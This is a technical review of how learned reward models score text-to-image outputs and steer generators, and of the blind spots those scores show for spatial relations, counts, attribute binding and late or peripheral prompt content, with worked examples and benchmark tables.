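# Compositional blind spots in learned reward models and what optimized generators neglect as a result

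## How a learned reward model scores an image and steers a generator

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. Its pictures vary from one run to the next, and some are much better than others. A reward model is a second trained model that takes a prompt and an image and returns a score for how well the image matches the prompt. Developers use this score in place of a human judge, either to pick the best of several images or to train the generator further so that its images score higher. They took the idea from language models, where reward models learn from human comparisons of written answers.

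The substitution works only to the extent that the score changes when the image gets better or worse. Many reward models give almost the same score to an image with errors of composition, meaning errors in which attribute belongs to which object, how the objects relate, or how many there are. A kind of error that leaves the score almost unchanged is a blind spot of the reward model. Optimizing a generator for such a score does little to prevent the error, and the generator may neglect that part of the prompt altogether.

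### What a prompt asks for

The prompt "three red cups to the left of a blue plate, on a wet street" contains several requirements, and an image can miss any one of them while meeting the rest.

| Requirement | In the prompt | An image that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | cups and a plate | Three red cups on a wet street, with no plate |
| Attribute binding | red goes with the cups, blue with the plate | Three blue cups to the left of a red plate, on a wet street |
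| Relation | cups to the left of the plate | Three red cups to the right of a blue plate, on a wet street |
| Count | three cups | Four red cups to the left of a blue plate, on a wet street |
| Peripheral content | a wet street | Three red cups to the left of a blue plate, on a kitchen table |

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,000 prompts covering attribute binding, relations, counts and combinations of these. The attributes include colour, shape and texture. The relations include positions in the plane of the picture ("on the left of"), positions in depth ("behind") and actions ("holding"). Binding errors are easy to miss at a glance because every word of the prompt can still have a counterpart in the image. For example, a generator asked for a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair may draw yellow curtains and a blue chair.

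Peripheral content is a looser category that covers whatever a prompt asks for besides its main subject: backgrounds, minor objects, limits on style, and clauses late in a long description.

### From human choices to a score

Most reward models for images learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two images for one prompt and a record of which one people preferred. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its pairs through a public web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie; the application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. The paper's experiments used 583,747 choices by 4,375 users. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators, who rated each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt from best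 to worst. Splitting the rankings into pairs gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts.

Each pair of images gets a single judgment that covers both how well an image matches the prompt and how good it looks. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Human Preference Score v2* that the two can conflict, and their annotators had to trade one against the other. The judgments are also noisy. When Kirstain and colleagues asked people to predict which image a user had chosen, the predictions were 68.0% accurate, against 56.8% for a random baseline (a tie could earn half a point).

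The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,c)$ for the score of image $x$ under prompt $c$, $x_w$ for the image that people preferred and $x_l$ for the other one. The model sets the probability of that preference to

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

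and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big).$$

Suppose image A shows the three red cups correctly and image B shows four, and a partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the model assigns a probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ to people preferring A. If they did prefer A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If they preferred B, perhaps because the light on the street was prettier, the loss is $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order more than twice as strongly as it would have reinforced the current order had they preferred A. The loss contains no term for the reason behind a choice. It also depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every image for a prompt would change nothing, and a score of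 1.2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other images for the same prompt.

Individual reward models differ slightly in how they learn from preferences. Kirstain and colleagues treat a tie as a 50–50 preference, which pulls the two scores together. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with a bell curve whose mean and width are learned, and averages the preference probability over the two images' curves. A wide curve moves the probability towards one half, which softens the penalty on pairs that the annotators may have labelled wrongly.

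### Where the number comes from

The formula leaves open what sort of network computes $r$. The oldest design still in use is the dual encoder, of which CLIP is the standard example. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each compresses its input into a single vector. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, raising the similarity between the vectors of an image and its true caption and lowering it for mismatched ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned that similarity into a score without any further training:

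$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0),$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the text vector and $\mathbf{v}$ the image vector. The factor 2.5 only stretches the range, since the cosines that they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4. In the version they used, the whole prompt about cups, plate and street becomes a list of 512 numbers before it meets anything from the image.

PickScore, the reward model of Kirstain and colleagues, keeps this architecture and fine-tunes a larger CLIP model on their preference pairs. Training took under an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. The model predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for the untuned model. It also often gave the higher score to the prettier image where CLIP had not, sometimes even when that image was less faithful to the prompt. HPSv2, from Wu and colleagues, is also a fine-tuned CLIP model, trained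 on their dataset of about 798,000 human choices. ImageReward uses BLIP instead and combines image and text features through cross-attention, in which parts of one input determine how much weight parts of the other receive. A small network then reduces the result to a single number.

A second group of scorers builds on vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input. HPSv3 replaces the VLM's text output with a small scoring network and is trained on 1.17 million comparisons. Ma and colleagues drew many of the images from newer generators and added real photographs to mark the upper end of quality. For most of the data, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) kept the text output in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. Their model, UnifiedReward, outputs either a written score for one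 image or a sentence stating which of two is better. They trained it on about 236,000 examples covering both images and video, using the ordinary loss for predicting text rather than Bradley-Terry.

It is also possible to skip the preference data. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put a yes-or-no question to a model trained for answering questions about images: does this figure show "three red cups to the left of a blue plate, on a wet street"? They then ignore the answer itself and read off the probability that the model assigned to the word "Yes":

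$$\text{VQAScore}(x, c) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid x,\, \text{question}(c)).$$

Probabilities of 0.83 and 0.55 would both produce the answer "yes", so the probability gives a graded score, while the answer alone would give only yes or no. The question is not about beauty, and the calculation uses no human preferences.

Most of these scorers were still in use as rewards in late 2026. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) count CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 among the widely used reward models, but find them all weak on composition. Untuned models also serve as rewards. *CAST* (2026) trains image generators against a frozen verifier, whose weights stay fixed while the generator learns. *DEPICT* (2026) still uses VQAScore's original question, but as part of a metric for evaluating images rather than for training. The clearest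 evidence for UnifiedReward dates from 2025, when Wang and colleagues used it to label preference pairs and then trained a generator directly on those pairs.

### Choosing images and changing the generator

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n. The generator draws $n$ images for a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring one is the output:

$$x^* = \underset{x_i \in \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x_i, c).$$

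If four images of the cups score 0.4, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3, the user gets the second. Xu and colleagues show images that ImageReward scored highest among 64 candidates. Kirstain and colleagues varied the random starting noise and the phrases added to the prompt, such as "award-winning". Human raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to the generator's plain output 71.4% of the time.

Best-of-n doesn't change the generator, so it can only select from images the generator can already produce. If one image in twenty meets every requirement of the cups prompt, sixteen samples have about a 56% chance of including at least one fully correct image, and the user sees it only if the reward model also ranks it first. The method also requires generating $n$ images for every image delivered.

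RL post-training (RL for reinforcement learning) pays the cost in advance, by changing the generator's weights so that its ordinary outputs score higher. Its standard objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D},\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator being trained, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the new distribution of images has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If a change in the weights raises the average score by 0.5 and the divergence from 0 to 2, it raises the objective by 0.3 at $\beta = 0.1$ but lowers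 it by 0.1 at $\beta = 0.3$.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reward scores to train flow-matching generators, the type behind many recent image models. For each prompt, the generator draws a group of images and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. It then makes the steps that led to above-average images more probable and the others less probable, in small, clipped updates. Flow-matching generators are normally deterministic once they have their starting noise, which would leave the algorithm few alternatives to compare, so *Flow-GRPO* adds randomness at every step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images.

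They also tested the effect of the KL penalty. With PickScore as the reward and no penalty, the images kept their measured quality but their variety collapsed. They class this as reward hacking, in which the score rises while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. With a suitable penalty, the generator reached a similarly high reward and kept its image quality, but training took longer. However, the penalty depends on distance from the original generator and contains no information about which requirements an image meets.

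Some methods don't use RL. A reward model is a differentiable network, so Xu and colleagues could calculate how each small change in an image would alter its score and pass that signal back into the generator. Their diffusion model built an image by removing noise over 40 steps. The scores separated good images from bad only after about step 30, so the researchers applied the signal at a randomly chosen late step.

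### GenEval and GenEval 2

Researchers need a check that does not depend on the reward model they trained against to tell whether the generator now follows prompts better. The most common one has been the *GenEval* benchmark (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), although Liu and colleagues also used it as a reward. It has 553 short template prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. An object detector finds the objects, and the benchmark uses its output to check counts and positions. CLIP then classifies the colour of each cropped object. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. In 2023, these verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

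That agreement did not last. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements on eight generators and found that GenEval's detector increasingly failed correct images from newer generators. The detector gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to audit 227 images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them. GenEval scores are therefore poor evidence of small differences between recent generators.

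The replacement by Kamath and colleagues has 800 prompts of three to ten atoms each. An atom is the smallest part of a prompt that a checker can verify alone, such as an object, count, attribute or relation. For example, "three red cups to the left of a blue plate" has six. A VLM answers one question per atom, and the benchmark averages the probabilities of the right answers. If five atoms get 0.95 and the count gets 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.65, so the geometric mean is closer to a rule that fails the whole image for one wrong atom. By human judgement, the best generator of late 2025 got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a geometric score of 44.6, and *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reaches 84.3 with a system that may generate or edit up to five times per prompt.

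Neither benchmark would test the wet street. GenEval's templates include at most two objects, and GenEval 2's attributes are colours, materials and patterns, so neither score measures peripheral content.

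## Testing whether a reward model notices relations and counts

GenEval and GenEval 2 score generators, so they don't directly show whether a reward model's score falls when an image gets a relation or a count wrong. Comparing the reward model's scores for two generated images for the cups prompt, one correct and one with the cups on the wrong side of the plate, is an unreliable test because the images will almost always differ in other ways too. If the correct image is also sharper, a reward model whose scores don't depend on left and right will still score it higher and pass the test. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the image fixed and changing the caption.

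### One image, two captions

Their test has four steps:

1. Take an image with known content, such as a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate.
2. Pair it with a true caption ("a cup to the left of a plate") and a false one ("a cup to the right of a plate").
3. Compute the reward model's score for the image under each caption.
4. Count a win if the true caption gets the higher score, and report the share of wins over the whole benchmark.

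Guessing wins 50% of the time. With $c_w$ for the true caption and $c_l$ for the false one, the test uses the Bradley-Terry formula with captions in the place of images:

$$P(c_w \succ c_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,c_w) - r(x,c_l)\big).$$

The true caption wins whenever this exceeds one half. The beauty of the image doesn't affect which caption wins. The score can be written as $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$, where $a(x)$ is the image's average score over all captions and $m(x,c)$ is the remainder, which depends on how the image and the caption fit together. Both captions have the same $a(x)$, so it cancels. If $a(x)$ is 0.90 and the remainders are 0.15 for the true caption and 0.10 for the other, the true caption wins by 0.05, and it would still win by 0.05 if better lighting raised $a(x)$ to 1.40.

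Su and colleagues built their shared-image pairs (one image with two captions, of which only one is true) from five existing benchmarks for vision-language models. The right answer became the true caption, and an altered answer or a wrong multiple-choice option became the false one. The benchmarks change different things:

- Winoground keeps the same things in the caption but rearranges them, as in "a cup on a plate" and "a plate on a cup".
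- SugarCrepe has three parts. Add inserts an object or attribute that the image lacks, Replace substitutes one for another, and Swap exchanges attributes between objects, so that red cups and a blue plate become blue cups and a red plate.
- CV-Bench contributes two sets of questions about images, one on how objects relate in space and one on how many there are. The false caption gives a wrong relation or a wrong number.
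- WhatsUp changes a position, either within the frame ("in the top left") or relative to another object ("above").
- CountBench changes a number, with counts up to ten.

The table gives the percentage of wins. The last row is a different test, in which the reward model predicts which of two images people preferred in held-out comparisons from ImageReward's dataset.

| Test | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | VQAScore | UnifiedReward |
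|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| SugarCrepe Add | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| SugarCrepe Replace | 85.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| SugarCrepe Swap | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| CV-Bench relations | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| WhatsUp | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 84.6 | 74.9 |
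| CV-Bench counts | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| CountBench | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| Human preferences | 57.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 60.0 |

On positions, CLIP and the three older reward models are at chance. Given a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate, PickScore and HPSv2 are about as likely to give the higher score to "right" as to "left". Accuracies on Winoground are slightly higher, at 54% to 57%. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) lists 400 examples for Winoground, each with two images, so the sampling error is roughly two percentage points and these accuracies are probably a little better than guessing.

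These four models do much better when the false caption names the wrong things. On SugarCrepe's additions, ImageReward scores the true caption higher 96.1% of the time, and even PickScore does so 81.6% of the time. An object added to the caption is missing from the picture, so an image that lacks a plate its prompt asks for should usually score lower. Attribute binding falls between spatial relations and additions, at 64.9% for PickScore and 83.9% for ImageReward. These models are near chance on spatial relations, but not on composition as a whole.

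CLIP and HPSv2 win about 80% of the time on CountBench but less than 60% of the time on the counting part of CV-Bench. Su and colleagues don't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that CountBench pairs web images with captions that state the number, much like CLIP's training data, whereas CV-Bench's objects are scattered through ordinary scenes. If so, the CV-Bench figure better indicates whether a score would catch a wrong count in a busy scene.

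HPSv3 is far better than the older models on positions, with 85.9% on WhatsUp, but it has the lowest accuracy of all seven models on additions and replacements. It also does worse than the VLM it started from on seven of the eight tests, because training on preferences weakened abilities the VLM already had. VQAScore, which involves no preference training, does well on most of the tests but predicts human preferences no better than CLIP. HPSv2, by contrast, beats CLIP by more than eight points on human preferences but does no better than guessing on either test of spatial relations. A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognizes spatial relations.

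Written reasoning did not help in the one case Su and colleagues tested. UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons at length before answering, scored 68.8% on WhatsUp, compared with 74.9% for the plain version. However, its developers trained it only to compare two images, and the test required it to rate one at a time, so its score may understate its ability.

### What the caption test can miss

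Best-of-n and RL post-training compare images for a single caption, so a test that compares captions is useful only if failures on captions carry over to images.

In the extreme case, reversing the relation in the caption leaves the score of every image unchanged, so that $r(x, c_{\text{left}}) = r(x, c_{\text{right}})$ for all $x$. Given one image with the cup on the left and another with it on the right, the same image scores higher under both captions, but it matches only one of them. The reward model therefore picks the correct image for exactly one of the two prompts.

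A reward model has a blind spot in the strict sense if its score hardly moves when the caption changes. An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence of this than a small score difference, because it shows only which caption scored higher, not by how much. The scores could in principle swing widely in random directions, which would be noise rather than a blind spot, though no more useful for selecting images.

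High accuracy can be misleading too. In the example above, the true caption won by 0.05, and a reward model that did this on every pair would get 100%. But if the lighting in different images of the cup moved the score by 0.30, best-of-n would still mostly select for lighting. The test cancels $a(x)$ to isolate the part of the score that depends on the caption, so it doesn't show how large that part is compared with everything else. High accuracy on captions is therefore necessary for reliable selection but not sufficient.

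There are two smaller concerns. Unlike a preference for certain images, a preference for certain captions does not cancel out. In SugarCrepe's additions, for example, the false caption is the longer one, so a reward model that scored long captions lower would win some comparisons without using the image. The benchmarks also consist largely of real photographs, while a reward model in use scores generated images, which have their own artefacts and odd compositions.

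Su and colleagues also tested best-of-n directly. They generated 50 images for each GenEval prompt and used each reward model to select among them. With FLUX.1-schnell as the generator, going from 4 to 50 candidates raised GenEval accuracy from 70.1% to 71.6% with PickScore and from 71.2% to 75.5% with HPSv3. That fits the caption results. But CLIP, which was at chance on WhatsUp, reached 75.7%, the highest of the seven models in the table. With SD-Turbo as the generator, CLIP came last at 57.3% and HPSv3 came first at 62.4%.

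The rank correlation between the seven models' average scores on the eight caption tests and their best-of-50 results is about 0.6 for SD-Turbo and 0.5 for FLUX.1-schnell. With only seven models, neither figure is strong evidence of a link. GenEval is also an imperfect check, because only one of its six tasks concerns position and it uses CLIP to classify colours, which may favour CLIP as a selector.

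### PickScore and GenEval 2 on the same images

In *CAST*, Yu and Lu ran a much larger comparison, scoring 307,772 generated images with both PickScore and GenEval 2. The images came from four strong generators: Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and Z-Image.

PickScore's mean was between 0.887 and 0.907 for each generator, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of the mean. GenEval 2's means were between 0.734 and 0.829, with standard deviations of 18% to 23% of the mean. Yu and Lu conclude that PickScore has saturated on strong generators and so gives RL almost no signal to learn from.

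The spread alone does not establish this. A preference score has no natural zero, and Yu and Lu do not say how they put PickScore on a scale with a maximum near 1. Scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 have a standard deviation of about 2% of their mean. Subtracting 0.80 from each raises that to 16% without changing the ranking or the gaps. *Flow-GRPO* would treat the two sets identically because it standardizes the scores within each group, giving the three images about −1.2, 0 and 1.2 in both cases. A narrow spread does mean that standardizing magnifies very small differences, so the outcome of training depends on whether those differences follow correctness.

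Yu and Lu also paired images generated from the same prompt and checked whether PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked them in the same order. The two scorers agreed on 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated scores. This test is closer to real use than the caption test because it compares images under one prompt and uses recent generators. However, it covers only one preference model, and it combines all kinds of atoms into a single score, so it cannot show whether PickScore misses relations more often than colours.

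PickScore may still do its own task well despite the low agreement. Its developers trained it to predict which image people would choose, and people may well choose a beautiful image with four cups over a dull one with three. Yu and Lu did not measure how often human choices agree with GenEval 2. Their result shows that raising PickScore is a poor way to get more atoms right, though it may improve other things.

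### How far GenEval 2 can serve as ground truth

The agreement figure depends on the accuracy of GenEval 2, whose scores come from a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. Kamath and colleagues tested GenEval 2 against human labels using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen image people judged fully correct scores higher than a randomly chosen image they judged wrong. GenEval 2 with the geometric mean reaches 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks the same VLM a single question about the whole prompt.

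The 94.5% AUROC probably overstates how accurately images from the same prompt would be ranked. The two images in the AUROC calculation usually come from different prompts, and often from different generators. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 58% of the three-atom prompts fully right and 4% of the ten-atom prompts, so a score that simply fell with prompt length would already separate many correct images from incorrect ones. Best-of-n and RL compare images from the same prompt, so prompt length can't help distinguish them. Kamath and colleagues report no accuracy for that case.

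The judge also scores verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over" much lower than people do. It gave the four strongest generators an average of 31.4 on them, while people gave 65.0. Its scores for the other skills followed the human pattern much more closely. So if PickScore and GenEval 2 disagree about whether a dog is chasing a cat, GenEval 2 could easily be wrong.

Another concern is that the generators in Yu and Lu's comparison are newer than the judge. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less with people when it scored generators released after the VLM it uses. The drop was smaller when they asked one question per atom, but they warn that it could grow as generators change further.

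One precaution is to add a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official judge and InternVL3.5-38B, a VLM from a different developer that answers the same questions. A gain that appears under both is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Errors that the two VLMs share would still go undetected.

Many pairs also can't be ordered meaningfully by any judge. FLUX.2-dev averages at least 0.95 on 18.8% of GenEval 2's prompts. Two images that score 0.981 and 0.978 are probably both correct, and PickScore's ranking will match that order about half the time by chance.

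All this noise pulls the agreement towards 50%, so it makes PickScore look worse than it is. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose GenEval 2 orders a pair correctly with probability $g$, PickScore does so with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = gp + (1-g)(1-p).$$

If $g$ were only 0.75, the observed agreement of 52.5% to 56.7% would imply that PickScore orders between 55% and 63% of pairs correctly. So PickScore would be a weak guide to composition even if GenEval 2 were fairly unreliable. GenEval 2 seems good enough to support that conclusion, but not to measure PickScore's accuracy precisely.

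### Comparing the scores with human judgement

The most direct evidence would come from people marking each kind of error in generated images. Two papers from 2025 come close. One of them, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, correlates automatic scores with human ratings of images for each category of prompt in *T2I-CompBench++*. No scorer is best in every category. VQAScore has the highest correlation for 2D spatial relations, followed by a scorer from the HPS family. For non-spatial relations, the HPS scorer is first and ImageReward second. ImageReward is first for shape and texture.

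The older reward models look better in these rankings than on the caption test, but ranking near the top does not mean correlating strongly with human judgement. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) collected human judgements of spatial relations in 2,000 images from SDXL, Kandinsky 3 and other generators of that period. ImageReward's correlations with those judgements ranged from 0.27 to 0.35.

That is weak, but stronger than expected from a model that scores 52.0% on WhatsUp. Missing objects probably explain it. If the plate is absent, the cup cannot be to the left of it, so people mark the relation as wrong. ImageReward also gives the image a lower score, because it penalizes missing objects heavily. Its scores then correlate with people's relation judgments even if it is entirely insensitive to direction. Newer generators leave out objects much less often, so this indirect signal should fade as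 they improve, leaving mainly the errors that the caption test isolates.

For recent generators, the main audit is by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of images from models such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Three professional annotators compared each pair, and they agreed with one another 95.3% of the time on the pairs that remained after filtering. The reward models' accuracy was much lower:

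| Scorer | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 |
| VQAScore | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 58.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted as a judge | 64.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted as a judge | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted as a judge | 74.4 |

The pairs are harder than average by design. Before human annotation, nine VLMs judged every pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This would tend to remove pairs where one image has an obvious fault, such as a missing object, so accuracy would probably be higher on an ordinary set of images. The annotators also gave an overall preference, and the published results do not separate relations, counts and colours. ImageReward's 54.0% could reflect errors of composition, changes in taste, or images unlike those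 it was trained on.

Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs whose images came from two different generators, but on only 59.1% when both came from the same one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 79.7% and 70.4%. Hu and colleagues give this breakdown only for the five best judges, so the drop for PickScore or HPSv3 is unknown. Best-of-n and RL post-training normally compare images from a single generator, where even the strongest judges were less reliable.

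## Background details and the later parts of long prompts

Most of the tests described so far use short prompts. Prompts in the original T2I-CompBench average about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a careful description of a scene can run to several hundred. In a prompt that long, a requirement may not affect the score because the reward model never processes it, because the encoder gives it little weight, or because it is only one of twenty requirements.

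### Text past the input limit

CLIP's text encoder has room for 77 tokens, including one marker for the start of the text and one for the end. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this is about three or four sentences. Software that uses CLIP normally cuts off any text beyond the limit. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned CLIP models, so the limit applies to them too. Reward models built on VLMs, such as HPSv3, can read much longer prompts.

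Suppose a prompt spends 90 tokens on the glaze of the three red cups, the pattern on the blue plate and the angle of the light, and then ends with "on a wet street". Write $c_{\le 77}$ for the part that fits. Then

$$r(x, c) = r(x, c_{\le 77}) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Changing the ending to "on a kitchen table" doesn't affect any score. An image with a wet street can still win, but only for another reason, such as its pretty reflections.

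The prompts in the usual benchmarks are too short to reveal this. Those in *DetailMaster* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) are longer, averaging 285 tokens, so PickScore, which reads only the first 77, would see about 27% of a typical one. It would see about 6% of a typical full image description from *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023), where the average is 1,279 tokens.

Even within the limit, later tokens count for less. In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often CLIP correctly matched images of 200 urban scenes with their captions as the captions grew longer. Accuracy rose only slowly beyond 20 tokens, so they put CLIP's effective length at no more than 20 tokens. They attribute this to CLIP's training captions, which were mostly short and so gave the weights for later positions little training.

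Another possible explanation for the 20-token figure is that long captions usually open with a summary, so later sentences may add less that helps identify the image. Lavoie and colleagues tested this by putting copies of "This is a photo." in front of the first two sentences of each caption, about 47 tokens, which moved the content later without changing it. Accuracy fell for all four encoders they tested, so position matters even when the content stays the same. For two of them, SigLIP and SigLIP2, accuracy fell sharply after only one or two copies.

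A larger input window doesn't remove the bias. Long-CLIP extends CLIP's window and trains on about a million long captions, yet Lavoie and colleagues found that swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its retrieval accuracy by 9.7 percentage points. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025), moving the opening segment to the end lowered Long-CLIP's score from 0.581 to 0.278. Even after training on shuffled captions, the model still dropped to 0.382 when the segment was moved.

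### Early words and large objects

Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, measured which objects dominate CLIP's vectors. They rendered scenes of two to five objects, drawn from 72 kinds, with one object larger than the rest. The captions were plain lists, such as "pizza and apple and desk".

The text encoder test compared the vector of a four-object caption with the vectors of single-object captions and recorded which object was closest. If the encoder weighted the objects equally, each would be closest about 25% of the time. In a CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset, the first object named was closest 64.0% of the time and the fourth 3.8%. The image test worked the same way, with one large object and three small ones. The large object was closest 85.5% of the time, and no small object was closest more than 6.4% of the time.

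They repeated both tests on COCO, a dataset of ordinary captioned photographs. The order effect was just as strong, at 67.9% for the first object named. The size effect was much weaker, and the largest of four objects was closest 39.4% of the time.

Abbasi and colleagues think that the size bias caused the order bias. The image encoder divides a picture into patches, and a large object covers more of them and receives more of the encoder's attention. In a sample of 200,000 images from LAION, captions tended to name the largest object early. Training the text vectors to match the image vectors would then favour early words. The order bias did grow as training went from 2 to 10 billion examples. In two encoders trained on text alone, the last object came out closest most often instead.

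The bias can change which caption wins. Abbasi and colleagues gave each photograph a true caption and a false one that named an absent object. With the absent object early in the false caption and the largest real object early in the true one, OpenAI's CLIP scored the true caption higher 63.5% of the time on COCO. When both objects moved to the end, the figure dropped to 26.4%, far below chance. In their example of the second arrangement, the false caption opens with the dog that fills the photograph, while the true caption leaves the dog until last. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a late error, but it does show that word order can outweigh a wrong object. (CLIP can favour early words and still fail to distinguish "a cup on a plate" from "a plate on a cup".)

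An object's place in the frame may also matter. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) breaks CLIP's image vectors down into weighted concepts. "Dog" ranked among the strongest concepts when the dog stood in the centre of the picture, and dropped out when it stood at the edge. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such losses happen.

All of these experiments tested encoders, not the reward models tuned from them. PickScore and HPSv2 probably inherit some of the bias, because fine-tuning does not reliably remove it. The outputs of two encoders tuned to reject nearly correct captions were still closest to the first of four objects 51.6% and 44.3% of the time. But preference training uses different data, and its effect on order and size bias remains unmeasured.

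### One missing item among twenty

Dilution would occur even in a reward model that read the whole prompt and had no such biases. Suppose that it checks $N$ requirements, gives each a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and reports the average:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

Missing one of $N$ requirements lowers the score by $1/N$, from 1.00 to 0.67 with three requirements but only to 0.95 with twenty. If better lighting adds 0.10 to the score, best-of-n will choose a well-lit image that lacks the wet street the prompt asked for over a duller, fully correct one when the prompt has more than ten requirements.

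The other requirements add noise too. If the images for a prompt meet each requirement independently and with the same probability, the correlation between the score and any one of the $N$ requirements is $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.58 for three requirements and 0.22 for twenty. With twenty, the wet street accounts for 5% of the variance in the score.

*Flow-GRPO* standardizes scores within each group, which helps only when the images are otherwise alike. If half the images show the wet street and score 1.00, and the other half omit it and score 0.95 as a result, standardizing turns the scores into 1 and −1, which gives a clear training signal about the street. If the images also differ in nineteen other respects, most of the signal reflects those differences.

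GenEval 2's geometric mean reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it. If nineteen atoms score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the geometric mean is still 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary average.

These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, because a learned reward model does not average over an explicit list. If the model also gives more weight to early words and large objects, a small object named late will count for less than $1/N$.

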